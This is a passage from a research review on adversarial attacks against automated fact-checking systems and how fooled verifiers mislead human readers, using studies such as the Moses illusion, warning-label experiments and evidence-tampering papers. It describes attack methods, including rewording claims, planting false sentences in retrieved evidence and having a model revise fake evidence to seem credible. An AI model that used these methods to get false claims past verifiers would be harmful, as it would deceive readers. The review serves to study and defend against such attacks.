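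The closest human evidence in the review by Ye and colleagues comes from experiments in which people learnt how reliable a statement or its source was. When told that a source was unreliable, people later rated its repeated statements as less true than new ones, by 0.73 standard deviations. It is less certain that signs that a statement was true strengthened the effect of repetition. The effect was 0.70 with such signs and 0.43 without them, but adjusting for other differences between the studies reduced the gap to 0.20, and it was no longer statistically significant under one set of assumptions about missing data.

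People therefore do respond to information about sources, and more clearly when it gives them a reason for doubt. But in those experiments the researchers supplied the information, whereas in an appeal to authority it comes from the person making the false claim, so a reader may discount "experts agree". If appeals to authority work at all, they probably work better on people than on a verifier that has the evidence, though this inference is weak because the experiments used a different kind of text.

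Appeals to popularity did about as badly against RoBERTa, at 5 and 6 per cent. One example reads "Everyone is celebrating One Dance as Drake's first number one single in 34 countries", but the evidence gives 15. A reader might take the celebration as a sign that the claim is common knowledge, or might pay less attention to the number. Hearing a claim often is different from being told that many people accept it, so experiments on repeated statements cannot settle whether these appeals make a false claim more or less believable.

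### Loaded language

Researchers have tested emotional wording much more directly, by changing the tone of a false claim while keeping its factual core. In *Emotional language reduces belief in false claims*, Phillips, Wang and colleagues (2025) took claims that fact-checkers had examined and wrote a calm and an emotional version of each. They ran two experiments with about 1,000 people each. Participants who saw no fact-check believed the emotional versions 4.1 per cent less in one experiment and 9.8 per cent less in the other.

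A third analysis covered 509 people and 32 news headlines, half of them true. Emotional wording lowered belief in both true and false headlines, but the reduction was 2.5 times as large for false ones. The wording therefore improved discernment, at least when true and false headlines were equally common. Most people see far more true news than false, so the main effect for them could be needless doubt about true stories.

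The effect of emotional wording varied widely between claims. Across all three experiments, the estimated average effect was −0.22, with a standard deviation of about 0.27 between claims. If the effects follow a bell curve, emotional wording would raise belief in roughly a fifth of claims. An attacker who could test many versions on people might find those cases.

Readers may also forget their doubts. *Shocking headlines spark initial doubt but eventually build belief* (Petrova, 2025) reports five experiments by Zhou and colleagues on headlines with openings such as "Shocking!" and "Warning!". Participants at first believed these headlines less than plain ones, but their belief had risen when they returned between two weeks and 54 days later. The researchers think that people remember the content longer than the tone that made them suspicious. The participants were Chinese and the headlines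 were true health news, so we can only infer that belief in false claims would rise in the same way. A study that measures belief only right after reading could still make loaded language look safer than it is.

An emotional claim can also spread without gaining belief. Phillips and colleagues found that, among tweets that had attracted Community Notes, those with more emotional language had more likes and reposts, after controlling for factors such as the author's number of followers. This is a correlation, and emotional tweets may also differ in subject.

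Martel and Rand (2020) found that encouraging people to rely on emotion increased their belief in false news but not in true news. Relying on emotion is different from reading emotional wording, because it changes how a person judges every headline. Loaded language changes only the headline it appears in and may make readers suspicious of it.

Only 4 per cent of the false FEVER claims with loaded language, and 3 per cent of the FEVEROUS ones, got past RoBERTa when it had the evidence. The technique seems to give an attacker little help in deceiving either models or people, apart from attracting attention. However, Phillips and colleagues used contested news stories, and emotional wording may affect readers differently in a sentence about a film or a seabird.

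### When people cannot agree on a vague claim

Leite and colleagues defend their finding that vagueness is so damaging by citing *AmbiFC*, a 2024 paper by Glockner and colleagues, as evidence that even human fact-checkers disagree about vague claims. This disagreement could also be an objection to their attack, because it seems unfair to count the verifier's answer as an error if careful people cannot agree on whether the claim is false.

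To build the dataset described in *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs*, Thorne, Glockner and colleagues (2021) turned yes-or-no questions that people had typed into a search engine into claims. They paid crowdworkers, not professional fact-checkers, to compare each claim with sections of a Wikipedia article. Agreement was fairly low, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.361. The crowdworkers disagreed about whether a section settled the claim about five times as often as they disagreed about whether it supported or refuted the claim. Vague claims explain only part of this disagreement, because the crowdworkers also had to find the relevant facts in long articles, and agreement rose to 0.522 for the introductions alone.

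Some of those claims were incomplete rather than obscure. "The legal drinking age is 18" is true in the United Kingdom and false in the United States, but the claim doesn't name a country. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) shows that such gaps matter in a related task, judging whether one sentence follows from another. Annotators hardly agreed on ambiguous sentences (kappa 0.12), but when the researchers spelled out the possible meanings, agreement on the clarified sentences rose to 0.67. The annotators could also recognise several meanings of the same sentence, so much of the original disagreement came from having to give one answer.

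The instructions for *AVeriTeC* (2023), the set of real-world claims mentioned earlier, include a "Claim Too Vague" label for sentences that annotators can read but cannot give a precise meaning, such as "Ohio is the best state". RoBERTa could only label a claim true or false. The annotator who checked the rewrites could call a claim impossible to settle, and rarely did so for the vague ones, which suggests that most of them were still false on a careful reading. But each rewrite apparently had only one annotator, so the check could not show whether a second person would have read it differently.

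The objection therefore lowers the attack's headline success rate, but not to zero. To measure the reduction, researchers could ask several raters to list every reasonable meaning of each vague rewrite that fooled the verifier, and count the rewrite as a valid success only if the claim is false under all of those meanings.

Disagreement among raters also doesn't show what readers believe. Raters compare a sentence with evidence and look for reasons the evidence might not support it. Someone scrolling past "approximately one and a half months" may not notice that it could mean 45 days or 50, and may remember only that the eggs take a long time to hatch.

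## Do readers miss small factual errors?

Many false claims are correct except for one name, date or number. If the verifier misses the wrong detail, a reader who knows the subject could still catch it. Since 1981, psychologists have studied how often people catch such errors, mostly using trick questions rather than news or posts.

### The Moses illusion

When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?", most people answer "two", although in the Bible Noah took the animals. The psychologists Erickson and Mattson asked people four questions of this kind, after warning them that some questions might be distorted and impossible to answer. People who knew the correct facts still gave answers like "two" 52.3 per cent of the time, as Speckmann and Unkelbach report in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (2020).

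Speckmann and Unkelbach ran their own version with 40 multiple-choice questions, half of which contained a wrong word. Every question included the option that it could not be answered. In an online experiment, 200 Americans chose that option for about a third of the distorted questions and only 2 per cent of the undistorted ones, so they understood the task. They still gave the expected answer to just over half of the distorted questions. The researchers then asked them for each correct name directly, for example which biblical figure took the animals on the ark. Excluding cases where a participant didn't know the name lowered the error rate only from 54 to 52 per cent.

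These rates may be too high for fact-checking, because they come from questions and claims are statements. A question about the number of animals directs people's attention to the number rather than the name. When Erickson and Mattson had people mark statements true or false, with the wrong name at the beginning, the error rate was 26.5 per cent. But people doing this task are looking for errors, which few people do when they scroll through a feed.

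### What makes an error easier to miss

Büttner (2002) tabulated two decades of these experiments in *Moses and the Ark*. The table gives some of the comparisons, and its result for payment comes from Speckmann and Unkelbach.

| What the researchers varied | Errors missed in one condition | Errors missed in the other |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the wrong word to the right one | Closely related: 29% | Less related: 16% |
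| Emphasis, using "It was ..." | On another word: 34% | On the wrong word: 9% |
| Underlined capitals | On another word: 32% | On the wrong word: 14% |
| Position of a closely related wrong word | Start of sentence: 25% | End of sentence: 24% |
| Instructions | Balance speed and accuracy: 33% | Put accuracy first: 18% |
| Payment | None: 48% | 30 cents won or lost per answer: 40% |

People are much more likely to miss a wrong name when it is similar to the right one. When Erickson and Mattson replaced Moses with Nixon, the illusion disappeared. A name that sounds like the right one can also mislead people, such as Louis Armstrong in a question about the first man on the Moon. In one experiment in Büttner's table, people answered 91 per cent of questions correctly when the wrong name was unrelated to the right one, but 51 per cent when it was close in both meaning and sound.

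Emphasis affects whether readers notice an error much more than position does. "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind on the ark" emphasises the name, so readers check it. They check details mentioned in passing less closely. When people listened to sentences containing false information, they correctly judged 89 per cent of those with the error in the main clause and 81 per cent of those with the error in a subordinate clause.

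Some of the benefit of capitals may come from response bias. Büttner notes that in experiments by Kamas and colleagues, capitals made people more willing to call a question distorted, apart from any improvement in telling distorted questions from sound ones.

Erickson and Mattson gave people a general warning, and the illusion still occurred. Asking people to put accuracy first nearly halved it in one experiment, while the chance to win up to €12 reduced it by only about a sixth. Speckmann and Unkelbach also cite research in which people missed fewer errors when they were experts or when the text took more effort to process. A wrong name might therefore be harder to notice in a fluent rewrite than in a clumsy one.

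### Why people miss errors they could correct

The usual explanation is partial matching, in which a reader compares a sentence with what they remember and accepts it if enough of the parts fit. *The Moses illusion* describes a quick comparison that flags possible mismatches, followed by a careful inspection only if something is flagged. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God involving water, so "Moses" fits well enough in Noah's place to avoid inspection. "Nixon" is inspected because he has too little in common with Noah.

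Experiments count against the idea that people notice the error but politely answer the question they think the researcher meant. Reder and Kusbit told some participants to ignore small errors and others to answer literally. Participants found ignoring errors easier, although it should take an extra step if people normally notice the error and then overlook it. The multiple-choice experiments also count against politeness, because participants could always choose the correct response.

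Difficulty recalling the right fact does not fully explain why readers miss errors. In Reder and Kusbit's experiments, people who had studied the relevant facts beforehand still missed 31 per cent of the errors, compared with 35 per cent for people who had not.

Readers can also miss an error because it fits the surrounding story. Barton and Sanford asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. Depending on the wording, 26 to 46 per cent noticed that survivors would not be buried when it was a plane crash, and 73 to 93 per cent when it was a bicycle crash. People associate plane crashes with deaths, so a question about burial seems to make sense.

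### Knowledge neglect

Psychologists use the term "knowledge neglect" for people's failure to use what they know. This can include coming to believe an error that contradicts their knowledge, but people can also miss an error without believing it. Someone who answers "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark may have read "Moses" and thought of Noah, in which case they have not come to believe anything false.

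Speckmann and Unkelbach asked American participants direct knowledge questions just after they had read 20 questions containing wrong words. They knew the correct answer in 73.2 per cent of cases, compared with 69.7 per cent for German students who took only the knowledge test. These results show no sign that the wrong names replaced the right ones, but this is only a rough comparison because the two groups answered partly different questions. A better test would ask the same people, some days later, about details they had seen in correct and distorted form.

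Repeated exposure to a wrong pairing can make the error harder to notice. In an experiment by van Oostendorp and Kok, some participants first memorised word pairs that linked the wrong name to other words from the sentence containing the error. They then missed 44 per cent of closely related errors, while people who had not learnt the pairs missed 30 per cent. A campaign that keeps linking the wrong person to an event might have a similar effect, even on people who could name the right person if asked.

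Knowledge neglect applies only to readers who know the right answer. Most readers don't know the facts behind a claim about an obscure film or a local official, so they may accept the wrong detail.

### Fool Me Twice

Fool Me Twice, a game by Eisenschlos and colleagues, tests people on less familiar facts by asking them to pick the false claim from a pair. A player could earn up to 120 points, about one for each second left on the clock, and each piece of evidence took 30 seconds off the clock. The writer received the points that the player had lost if the player chose correctly; otherwise, neither received points for the vote. Writers therefore did best with claims that other players could get right, but only slowly and with evidence.

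Players chose wrongly about 20 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This rate may understate how often a determined liar could fool people, because the game didn't reward writers for fooling anyone. Players also knew that exactly one of the two claims was false, whereas someone reading a single post has no such information.

Eisenschlos and colleagues examined 50 claims that both people and models had got wrong. About a quarter required reasoning about time. One was the false claim that animal hunts at the Colosseum continued until the 10th century. According to the evidence, they continued until at least 523. Another quarter required some other kind of reasoning, such as working out how two people were related. We can't tell from this sample whether wrong dates are harder to catch than wrong names, because it leaves out the claims that people or models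 got right.

| Judge | Evidence | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Players | On request, choosing between two claims | 79.6% |
| BERT | None | 61.9% |
| BERT | Found by a search system | 64.2% |
| BERT | Correct evidence supplied | 78.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, without reasoning | None | 54.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with reasoning | None | 80.3% |

The BERT scores are from 2021 and are now only of historical interest. The same kind of model scored 93.3 per cent on FEVER when given the correct evidence, so the game produced claims that were harder than FEVER's, as its designers intended.

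The last two rows come from *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, in which Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) tested models from 2025. They turned each claim into five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for a report confirming the claim. The scores average all five, so they probably understate how well the models would verify claims. Across the full set of false claims, about four-fifths of which came from the game, Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 84.0 per cent when asked neutrally but only 58.8 per cent when told to write the report. Its score of 80.3 per cent is close to the players' score, but the players had an easier choice and could see evidence.

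### The same illusion in language models

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) notes that early or smaller language models also often answered "two" to the Moses question, apparently by matching it to a familiar pattern. The original question is now a poor test because it and its explanation may have been in a model's training data.

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) wrote 50 new questions for *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*. One was about the architect of the Sagrada Família but put the church in the wrong city. A version of GPT-3 missed the error in 72 per cent of the questions even though it gave the correct fact when asked separately, much as people can overlook errors they know enough to catch. ChatGPT-4 answered 88 per cent correctly. Telling GPT-3 to check for invalid assumptions raised its share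 of correct answers from 18 to 54 per cent.

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) found much worse results for ChatGPT, which reported the error in 14 to 17 per cent of questions with a wrong word. The word's similarity to the correct one had no clear effect on ChatGPT, but it has a large effect on people. The two tests used different questions, so neither gives a general rate for models of that period.

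Two newer papers test language models on related errors. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) asked 350 questions about quantum computing that each contained a false assumption, such as that Shor's algorithm solves a far wider class of problems than it does. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 65.7 per cent correctly and GPT-5.2 Pro 64.9 per cent, about 14 and 17 points below their scores on ordinary open questions. These models are no longer among the strongest, and they may have made some of their mistakes because they lacked the knowledge, not because they failed to use it. *When Context Misleads* (2026) tested ten language models on short Dutch texts and found that they showed another human reading illusion, in which a text seems coherent when it isn't.

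Kim, Gal and colleagues (*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, 2026) reworded questions that models had answered wrongly to find out whether the models lacked the knowledge or had failed to use it. If any rewording with the same meaning produced a correct answer, they called the original mistake a semantic illusion, a term psychologists use for the Moses effect. About ten rewordings gave fairly stable results. A verifier that accepts one wording of a false claim may therefore have the knowledge to reject another. But the rewordings kept every detail the same, so the study did not test swapped names or dates.

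### A wrong date, person and number

The table gives rough expectations for three versions of this true sentence, each with one wrong detail: "Neil Armstrong became the first person to walk on the Moon in 1969, and 11 others followed him during the Apollo programme." These expectations are inferences from the experiments above, none of which compared all three kinds of error on the same readers.

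| Wrong detail | Hurried reader | Reader with evidence | Strong verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 instead of 1969 | Could easily miss it | Should catch it | Should catch it |
| Buzz Aldrin instead of Neil Armstrong | Will probably catch it if they know the story | Should catch it | Should catch it |
| 14 others instead of 11 | Will probably miss it | May miss it | Should catch it, with a greater risk of error |

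Aldrin is a close match for Armstrong, since both landed on the Moon on the same mission. In the experiments Büttner lists, people who knew the facts and were checking statements missed between a sixth and a third of closely related errors in most conditions without special emphasis. Hurried readers might miss more. The year 1968 is also close to the right answer, and it stands out less in the sentence than the name does. Many readers have never known how many people walked on the Moon, so they have nothing to compare the number with.

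A reader with an encyclopedia entry can check the name and date in a claim directly. But if the claim counts the people other than Armstrong who walked on the Moon, and the entry says that 12 people did in total, the reader must subtract one to check the number. Fool Me Twice suggests that people have trouble with such steps even when they can ask for evidence.

A strong verifier may already know all three facts, and poor evidence could be worse than none. In a small test by Usmanova and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 judged 63 real-world claims. It was right on 81.0 per cent without evidence, 87.3 per cent with the correct evidence and 38.1 per cent with passages from a simple keyword search. These results may not carry over to sentences with one swapped detail, partly because a search about the first Moon landing should find better evidence than a search about an obscure rumour.

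Numbers can be hard to check even with evidence. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 judged whether numerical claims in papers by AI research agents could be traced to the underlying results. It recognised 97 per cent of the traceable claims, but 11 of the 102 claims it accepted were not traceable. An untraceable number is not necessarily false, so this shows only that a strong model can accept a number without adequate support.

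If one sentence contained all three errors, a verifier would need to find only one to label the whole claim false. A reader who noticed that Aldrin was the wrong name might correct it and still remember the false detail that 14 others followed.

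## What happens to a reader who relies on a fooled fact-checker?

The experiments on edited texts mostly showed people the text alone. People who use a fact-checking tool also see the tool's response to the text, so an edit can mislead them without making the claim itself more convincing. An edit that fools the tool may stop a warning from appearing, or lead a chatbot to call the claim true and give reasons. If someone has tampered with the sources, the tool may also show the reader false evidence.

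### A missing warning

In May 2017, researchers ran an experiment with 2,994 Americans, using political headlines and warning labels modelled on Facebook's. People judged false headlines at least somewhat accurate 29 per cent of the time when no headline had a label, compared with 19 per cent for those labelled "Disputed" and 16 per cent for those labelled "Rated false". An edit that stopped such a label from appearing would therefore raise belief in a false headline by 10 to 13 percentage points.

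Martel and Rand (2024), in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers*, combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants and found that labels work on average, even for readers who distrust fact-checkers. However, at least one experiment found that labels made no difference to belief.

Warnings also affect the posts that do not carry one. A missing warning could mean that nobody has checked a headline, or that fact-checkers have checked it and found it true. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, use Bayes' rule to show that a rational reader who cannot tell which of these is the case should trust the headline a little more. If fact-checkers never make mistakes, the rule gives:

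chance that an unlabelled headline is true = p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × (1 − c))

Here p is the chance the reader gave the headline of being true before looking for a label, and c is the share of false headlines that the reader thinks fact-checkers catch. Suppose p is 30 per cent and the reader finds no label. A reader who thinks fact-checkers catch half of all false headlines should raise the estimate to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5), or 46 per cent. A reader who thinks they catch only 5 per cent should raise it to 31 per cent.

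Pennycook and colleagues tested this prediction in two studies. In Study 1, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no labels, and the other saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. In Study 2, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw no labels, a second saw "FALSE" stamped in red on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones.

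| False headlines | Study 1: rated accuracy (0 to 1) | Study 2: would consider sharing |
|---|---|---|
| No headline has a label | 0.220 | 29.8% |
| Labelled as disputed or false | 0.187 | 16.1% |
| Unlabelled, while other false headlines have labels | 0.229 | 36.2% |
| Unlabelled, while other false and true headlines have labels | Not tested | 26.9% |

The effect on belief was very small. In the main analysis, which covers both true and false headlines, belief in unlabelled ones rose by 0.011 on the scale from 0 to 1 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.005 to 0.018), about a third of the 0.032 fall for labelled ones. The effect on sharing was larger. Willingness to share unlabelled false headlines rose by 6.4 points, nearly half the 13.7-point fall for labelled ones. However, the labels in Study 2 were hard to miss, and the researchers had told participants that the fact-checking site Snopes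 had checked 75 per cent of the headlines, so a missing label was much stronger evidence that a headline was true than it is for a post on most platforms.

Labelling true headlines as well removed the effect, as the theory predicts. If every checked headline has a label, a missing label means only that nobody has checked it. The share of people who thought that fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines fell from 38.3 to 16.0 per cent.

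The 2017 experiment also tested for the implied truth effect and did not detect it. Belief in unlabelled false headlines rose by 0.02 points on a four-point scale when other headlines were labelled "Disputed" (95 per cent interval −0.07 to 0.11), and by 0.04 points when the labels read "Rated false" (−0.05 to 0.16). The estimate from Study 1, equivalent to about 0.03 points on that scale, is well within both intervals. The 2017 experiment was too imprecise to confirm or rule out such a small effect, so its result is not a true failure to replicate.

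Even a small rise in belief in unlabelled false headlines could matter if far more headlines are unlabelled than labelled. Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase average belief in false news if they cover fewer than a third of false headlines. By their estimates, labelling a share s of false headlines changes average belief by 0.011 × (1 − s) − 0.032 × s, which puts the threshold for belief at about 0.26. The same calculation for sharing gives 0.32. Both figures assume that the effect on unlabelled headlines stays the same size when labels are rare, but by Bayes' rule it should shrink. On X, only about 3 per cent of the posts that users asked Grok about displayed a Community Note, so few readers there have reason to treat a missing note as approval.

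When an edited claim escapes a label on a platform that labels other falsehoods, the attacker benefits from both the missing warning and the implied truth effect. In Study 2, 16.1 per cent of people were willing to share labelled falsehoods, compared with 36.2 per cent for unlabelled ones. Of this 20-point difference, about 14 points came from the missing warning and 6 from the implied truth effect. These sharing decisions were hypothetical, however, and in Study 1 the combined difference in rated accuracy was only 0.042 on a scale from 0 to 1.

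A missing warning matters most for readers who already want to believe the claim. In Study 2, the "FALSE" stamp reduced willingness to share by 17 points when the headline suited the reader's politics and by 11 points when it did not. Some psychologists had expected people to resist corrections more when they liked the claim.

Automated fact-checking could strengthen the implied truth effect, because software can check far more posts than people can. By the formula above, a reader who thinks the software catches 95 per cent of false headlines should raise the estimated chance that a headline is true from 30 per cent to 90 per cent when no warning appears. If attackers get half of false headlines past the software, the correct estimate is 46 per cent. The participants in Study 1 reacted much less strongly than the formula suggests, so the real danger is probably smaller, but the example shows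 how a verifier's good reputation can make its mistakes more harmful.

### A wrong verdict with an explanation

A reader who asks a chatbot about a post gets a verdict and the reasons for it. If an edit has fooled the chatbot, the reader gets an argument for the false claim.

*Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how such answers affect belief. More than 2,000 Americans judged 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants saw no fact-checks, some saw human-written fact-checks, and some saw answers from ChatGPT. ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false, yet only the human-written fact-checks made participants significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

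ChatGPT's answers about true headlines were much worse. It labeled only 3 of the 20 as true, gave uncertain answers on 13 and labeled 4 as false. Belief in those 4 headlines fell by about 13 percentage points, so a verifier that wrongly rejects a true claim can make readers less likely to believe it.

Belief also rose by about 9 points for the two false headlines that ChatGPT was unsure about. Adversarial edits often cause this kind of verdict by moving a false claim from Refuted to NotEnoughInfo. An unsure verdict might therefore do more harm than no verdict, perhaps because readers take "unsure" to mean that the claim could well be true, but two headlines are too few to establish this. ChatGPT never called a false headline true, so the experiment could not test the mistake that would help an attacker most.

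Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues did test that mistake, in an experiment published in 2025. They collected 20 judgements of headlines from each of 589 people. An AI system classified the headlines as true or false, sometimes wrongly, and sometimes explained its verdict. A wrong verdict with a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines, and lowered belief in true ones, more than a wrong verdict alone.

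The deceptive explanations also changed people's beliefs more than the honest ones did, though not necessarily because they were better arguments. Someone who already doubts a false headline can become only slightly more doubtful after reading an honest explanation, but a deceptive one can move them a long way towards belief. The researchers had a language model write the deceptive explanations on purpose, whereas a fooled verifier would be explaining a verdict it had reached by mistake. Either way, the reader sees an argument for the wrong answer, though a deliberate deception may be more polished.

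People found explanations with faulty logic less credible, so those explanations influenced them less. This offers readers some protection, but probably less in late 2026 than at the time of the experiment, since newer models make fewer obvious reasoning errors. Spotting faulty logic also doesn't protect readers from an explanation that reasons correctly from a false fact, such as "Kauai is the largest island in Fiji, so the claim is true."

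Si, Goyal and colleagues studied unintended mistakes in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2024). They had 80 crowdworkers judge claims from Fool Me Twice, the game whose writers tried to make false claims hard to spot. People were right 59 per cent of the time without help, 74 per cent with ChatGPT's explanations and 73 per cent with passages from Wikipedia. The explanations were also quicker to use than the passages. But when an explanation was wrong, people were right only about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

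Some of that poor result may be due to the difficulty of the claims, because ChatGPT probably made its mistakes on the harder ones. Each version of the test also had only about 16 participants. But difficulty alone would normally push scores towards 50 per cent, so a score well below that suggests that many participants followed the wrong explanation.

A verifier can improve readers' average accuracy and still help an attacker. Suppose readers judge 85 per cent of claims correctly when the verifier's explanation is right (an invented figure) and 35 per cent when it is wrong. If the verifier is right on 90 per cent of claims, readers are right on 80 per cent. If an attack lowers the verifier's accuracy to 60 per cent, readers are right on 65 per cent, which is still better than the 59 per cent they managed without help. But an attacker doesn't need to lower the average, because readers would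 be right on only 35 per cent of the claims where the edits fooled the verifier.

The models in all three experiments are now obsolete, so their error rates are a poor basis for estimating how often a verifier in late 2026 would be wrong. The readers' behaviour may be more relevant. People have good reason to stop checking the answers of a modern chatbot that is nearly always right, so its rare mistakes could mislead a larger share of those who see them. Testing this would require an experiment in which participants use a highly accurate verifier for some time before an adversarial edit fools it.

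### False evidence

Abdelnabi and Fritz measured how tampering with evidence changes a verifier's verdicts, but not whether the altered evidence convinces readers who check the source. They altered the Wikipedia sentences behind FEVER claims and tested a verifier built on BERT, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The verifier originally judged 71.2 per cent of false claims correctly. When they added rewritten sentences that agreed with the claims, accuracy fell to 38.4 per cent, although the genuine evidence was still in the collection. Nearly all the changed verdicts became Supported rather than NotEnoughInfo. Assuming the attack corrected no earlier mistakes, it succeeded on about 46 per cent of the claims the verifier had originally judged correctly.

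Adding even one sentence lowered accuracy to 44 per cent. Abdelnabi and Fritz suspect that the verifier relies on any sentence that agrees with the claim and gives too little weight to the rest. In one test, the verifier still supported the true claim that Fox 2000 Pictures released the film *Soul Food* after they added three false sentences crediting Columbia Pictures. The verdict was correct, but the same tendency would explain why one planted sentence is often enough to make a false claim pass. The verifier's training had not prepared it for contradictory evidence.

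They expected the attacks to affect people too, but left a user study for later because it would be hard to design. Researchers would have to make the tampering realistic without acting unethically, choose suitable topics and work out how to measure people's perception of the result. They would also have to account for participants' prior knowledge and whether they are professional fact-checkers or ordinary users. Testing whether Wikipedia's editors would catch the changes would be harder still, since it might mean putting false statements into the live encyclopedia. Nobody knows how many readers the same sentences would convince, because the fall from 71.2 to 38.4 per cent measures only their effect on a model.

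More recent models also accept false evidence. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MisBelief, a set of 4,800 false claims across eight subjects, including health, sport and politics. GPT-4.1 wrote the claims and three pieces of false evidence for each, then revised the evidence to make it more credible. One claim is that a solar eclipse would disrupt mobile phones across Latin America for hours. The revised evidence describes a segment on Chile's national television channel in which local astronomers supposedly explained the risk.

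Wan and colleagues asked six language models, one of them with and without step-by-step reasoning, to rate their belief in each claim from 1 to 5. After three rounds of revision, the false evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93.0 per cent. The average rating rose from about 1.8 to 3.4, or from disbelief to slightly above the middle of the scale. The percentage measures the rise relative to the starting rating, not the share of claims the models accepted, so it depends on where the scale starts. On a scale from 0 to 4, the same rise of 1.6 points would be an increase of almost 200 per cent.

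GPT-5 was the strongest model in the test, though it was no longer among the best by December 2026. Its average rating for the subtlest false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91. Qwen-turbo's ratings were 23.1 per cent higher with step-by-step reasoning than without. Unrevised evidence had little effect, so the models did not simply accept whatever came with the claim. But they were told to judge "based on the provided evidence" and had no genuine evidence to compare it with. Some of the increase may have come from following those instructions, and a verifier that could search the web might do better.

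Two experts in misinformation detection then rated the credibility of 200 pieces of the false evidence. The average rating was 3.79 out of 5. Wan and colleagues counted any score of 3 or more as credible and report that 89.5 per cent of the pieces met this threshold, although the instructions define 3 as "somewhat trustworthy but not fully convincing".

The experts rated how credible the evidence was but were not asked whether they believed the claim, so their ratings do not measure a change in belief. A person may find it credible that a television channel interviewed some astronomers and still doubt that an eclipse can disrupt phones. Another person may have already believed the claim, so the evidence did not change their mind. To measure a change, researchers need to find out how strongly people believe the claim with and without the evidence, either by asking the same people before and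 after they see it or by comparing a group that sees it with one that does not.

The average of 3.79 is also hard to interpret without ratings of genuine evidence. If real news items of the same length also averaged 3.8, the experts could not tell the fakes apart, whereas an average of 4.7 for real items would mean they had noticed something wrong. The experts were asked to avoid search engines, which probably made the evidence seem more credible than it would to someone who looked it up. But experts may be more suspicious than ordinary readers, so we can't tell whether a typical reader would give a higher or lower rating.

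False evidence can affect people who never see it by changing a chatbot's advice. Wan and colleagues asked models 800 questions such as "Do I need to get vaccinated?" before and after adding false evidence. GPT-5 changed its advice in 29 per cent of cases, often from cautious to riskier. Nobody in the study received or followed this advice, so the harm is still hypothetical. But users would find it difficult to spot the false claim's influence, because the answer might not mention the claim.

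As a defence, Wan and colleagues had a second model describe the intent behind each piece of evidence and place a warning before the evidence. This lowered belief ratings by 8.4 to 40.9 per cent, depending on the models involved. All 4,800 claims were false, so these results cannot show whether the warnings would also make models doubt genuine evidence. Experts rated the warnings' usefulness to social media users at an average of 4.22 out of 5, but this does not show whether the warnings change what people believe.

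### Can readers correct the tool by checking its sources?

Many fact-checking tools show their sources, so a careful reader might catch a mistake that the verifier missed. Whether this works depends on what the attacker changed.

| What went wrong | What the reader finds | What could correct the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reworded the claim | Genuine evidence, if the tool found the right page | Comparing the claim with the evidence |
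| Someone put invisible characters in the evidence | Evidence that looks normal | Reading the evidence |
| Someone removed the relevant fact | A true passage that does not settle the claim | A second source |
| Someone added a false sentence | A sentence that supports the claim, perhaps beside genuine evidence | Noticing a contradiction or finding a second source |
| Someone invented a source | A description of a report that may not exist | Looking for the original report |
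| No warning appeared | Nothing to check | Checking without being prompted |

Checking the sources works best when the attacker has changed only the claim. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people given only Wikipedia passages did as well as people given ChatGPT's explanations, and had no wrong verdict to follow. But people given both did no better than people given only the passages, so adding sources to a chatbot's answer doesn't guarantee that readers will use them to correct it. Checking also takes longer, and people often use fact-checking tools to save time.

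The tool may also retrieve the wrong page, because vague rewrites of a claim make the correct evidence much harder to find. A reader who opens an irrelevant source may conclude that no better evidence exists. To correct the verdict, the reader would have to run a new search, probably with more specific words than the claim provides.

Checking the evidence behind a verdict can reinforce a reader's mistake if an attacker planted that evidence. In the strongest planting attack on false claims that Abdelnabi and Fritz tested, the system retrieved 94.4 per cent of the planted sentences. A reader who opened the evidence would therefore usually find the false sentence, which would seem to confirm the verdict.

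Even so, people may notice things the verifier misses. The three planted sentences about *Soul Food* give release dates in 2004, 2009 and 2012, while the genuine sentence calls it a 1997 film. Anyone who read all four would have good reason to be suspicious. A tool that showed only the sentence best matching its verdict would hide this conflict, so showing conflicting evidence could help readers as well as the verifier.

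A second source is the best protection against tampering, because an attacker who can edit one website usually can't edit them all. Abdelnabi and Fritz point out that professional fact-checkers consult many sources, which limits the effect of a false edit to Wikipedia. But some false edits to Wikipedia have lasted for years, and one organised campaign on its Croatian edition lasted almost a decade. While false statements remain online, other websites can copy them, and a reader may mistake the copies for independent confirmation.

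Ordinary readers may rarely go this far. The experts who rated the MisBelief evidence didn't use search engines because the researchers asked them not to, and people scrolling through a feed may not search because they are in a hurry. Without searching, both groups judge the evidence by how credible it seems, and GPT-4.1 had revised it to seem more credible.

Checking sources helps readers least when a fooled verifier leaves a post without a warning. A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer can open the links beneath it, but nothing on an unlabelled post shows that a verifier checked it and got it wrong.

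## How can human judgements be turned into a measure of robustness?

A verifier is robust if its verdicts stay correct when someone edits a claim or its evidence. The attack success rate measures this for the model alone, so an attack that fools the verifier counts the same whether the edited claim misleads half of its readers or none. A human-centred measure would also reflect how the edited text affects people. But experiments have used human judgements in several ways, and each makes different attacks look dangerous.

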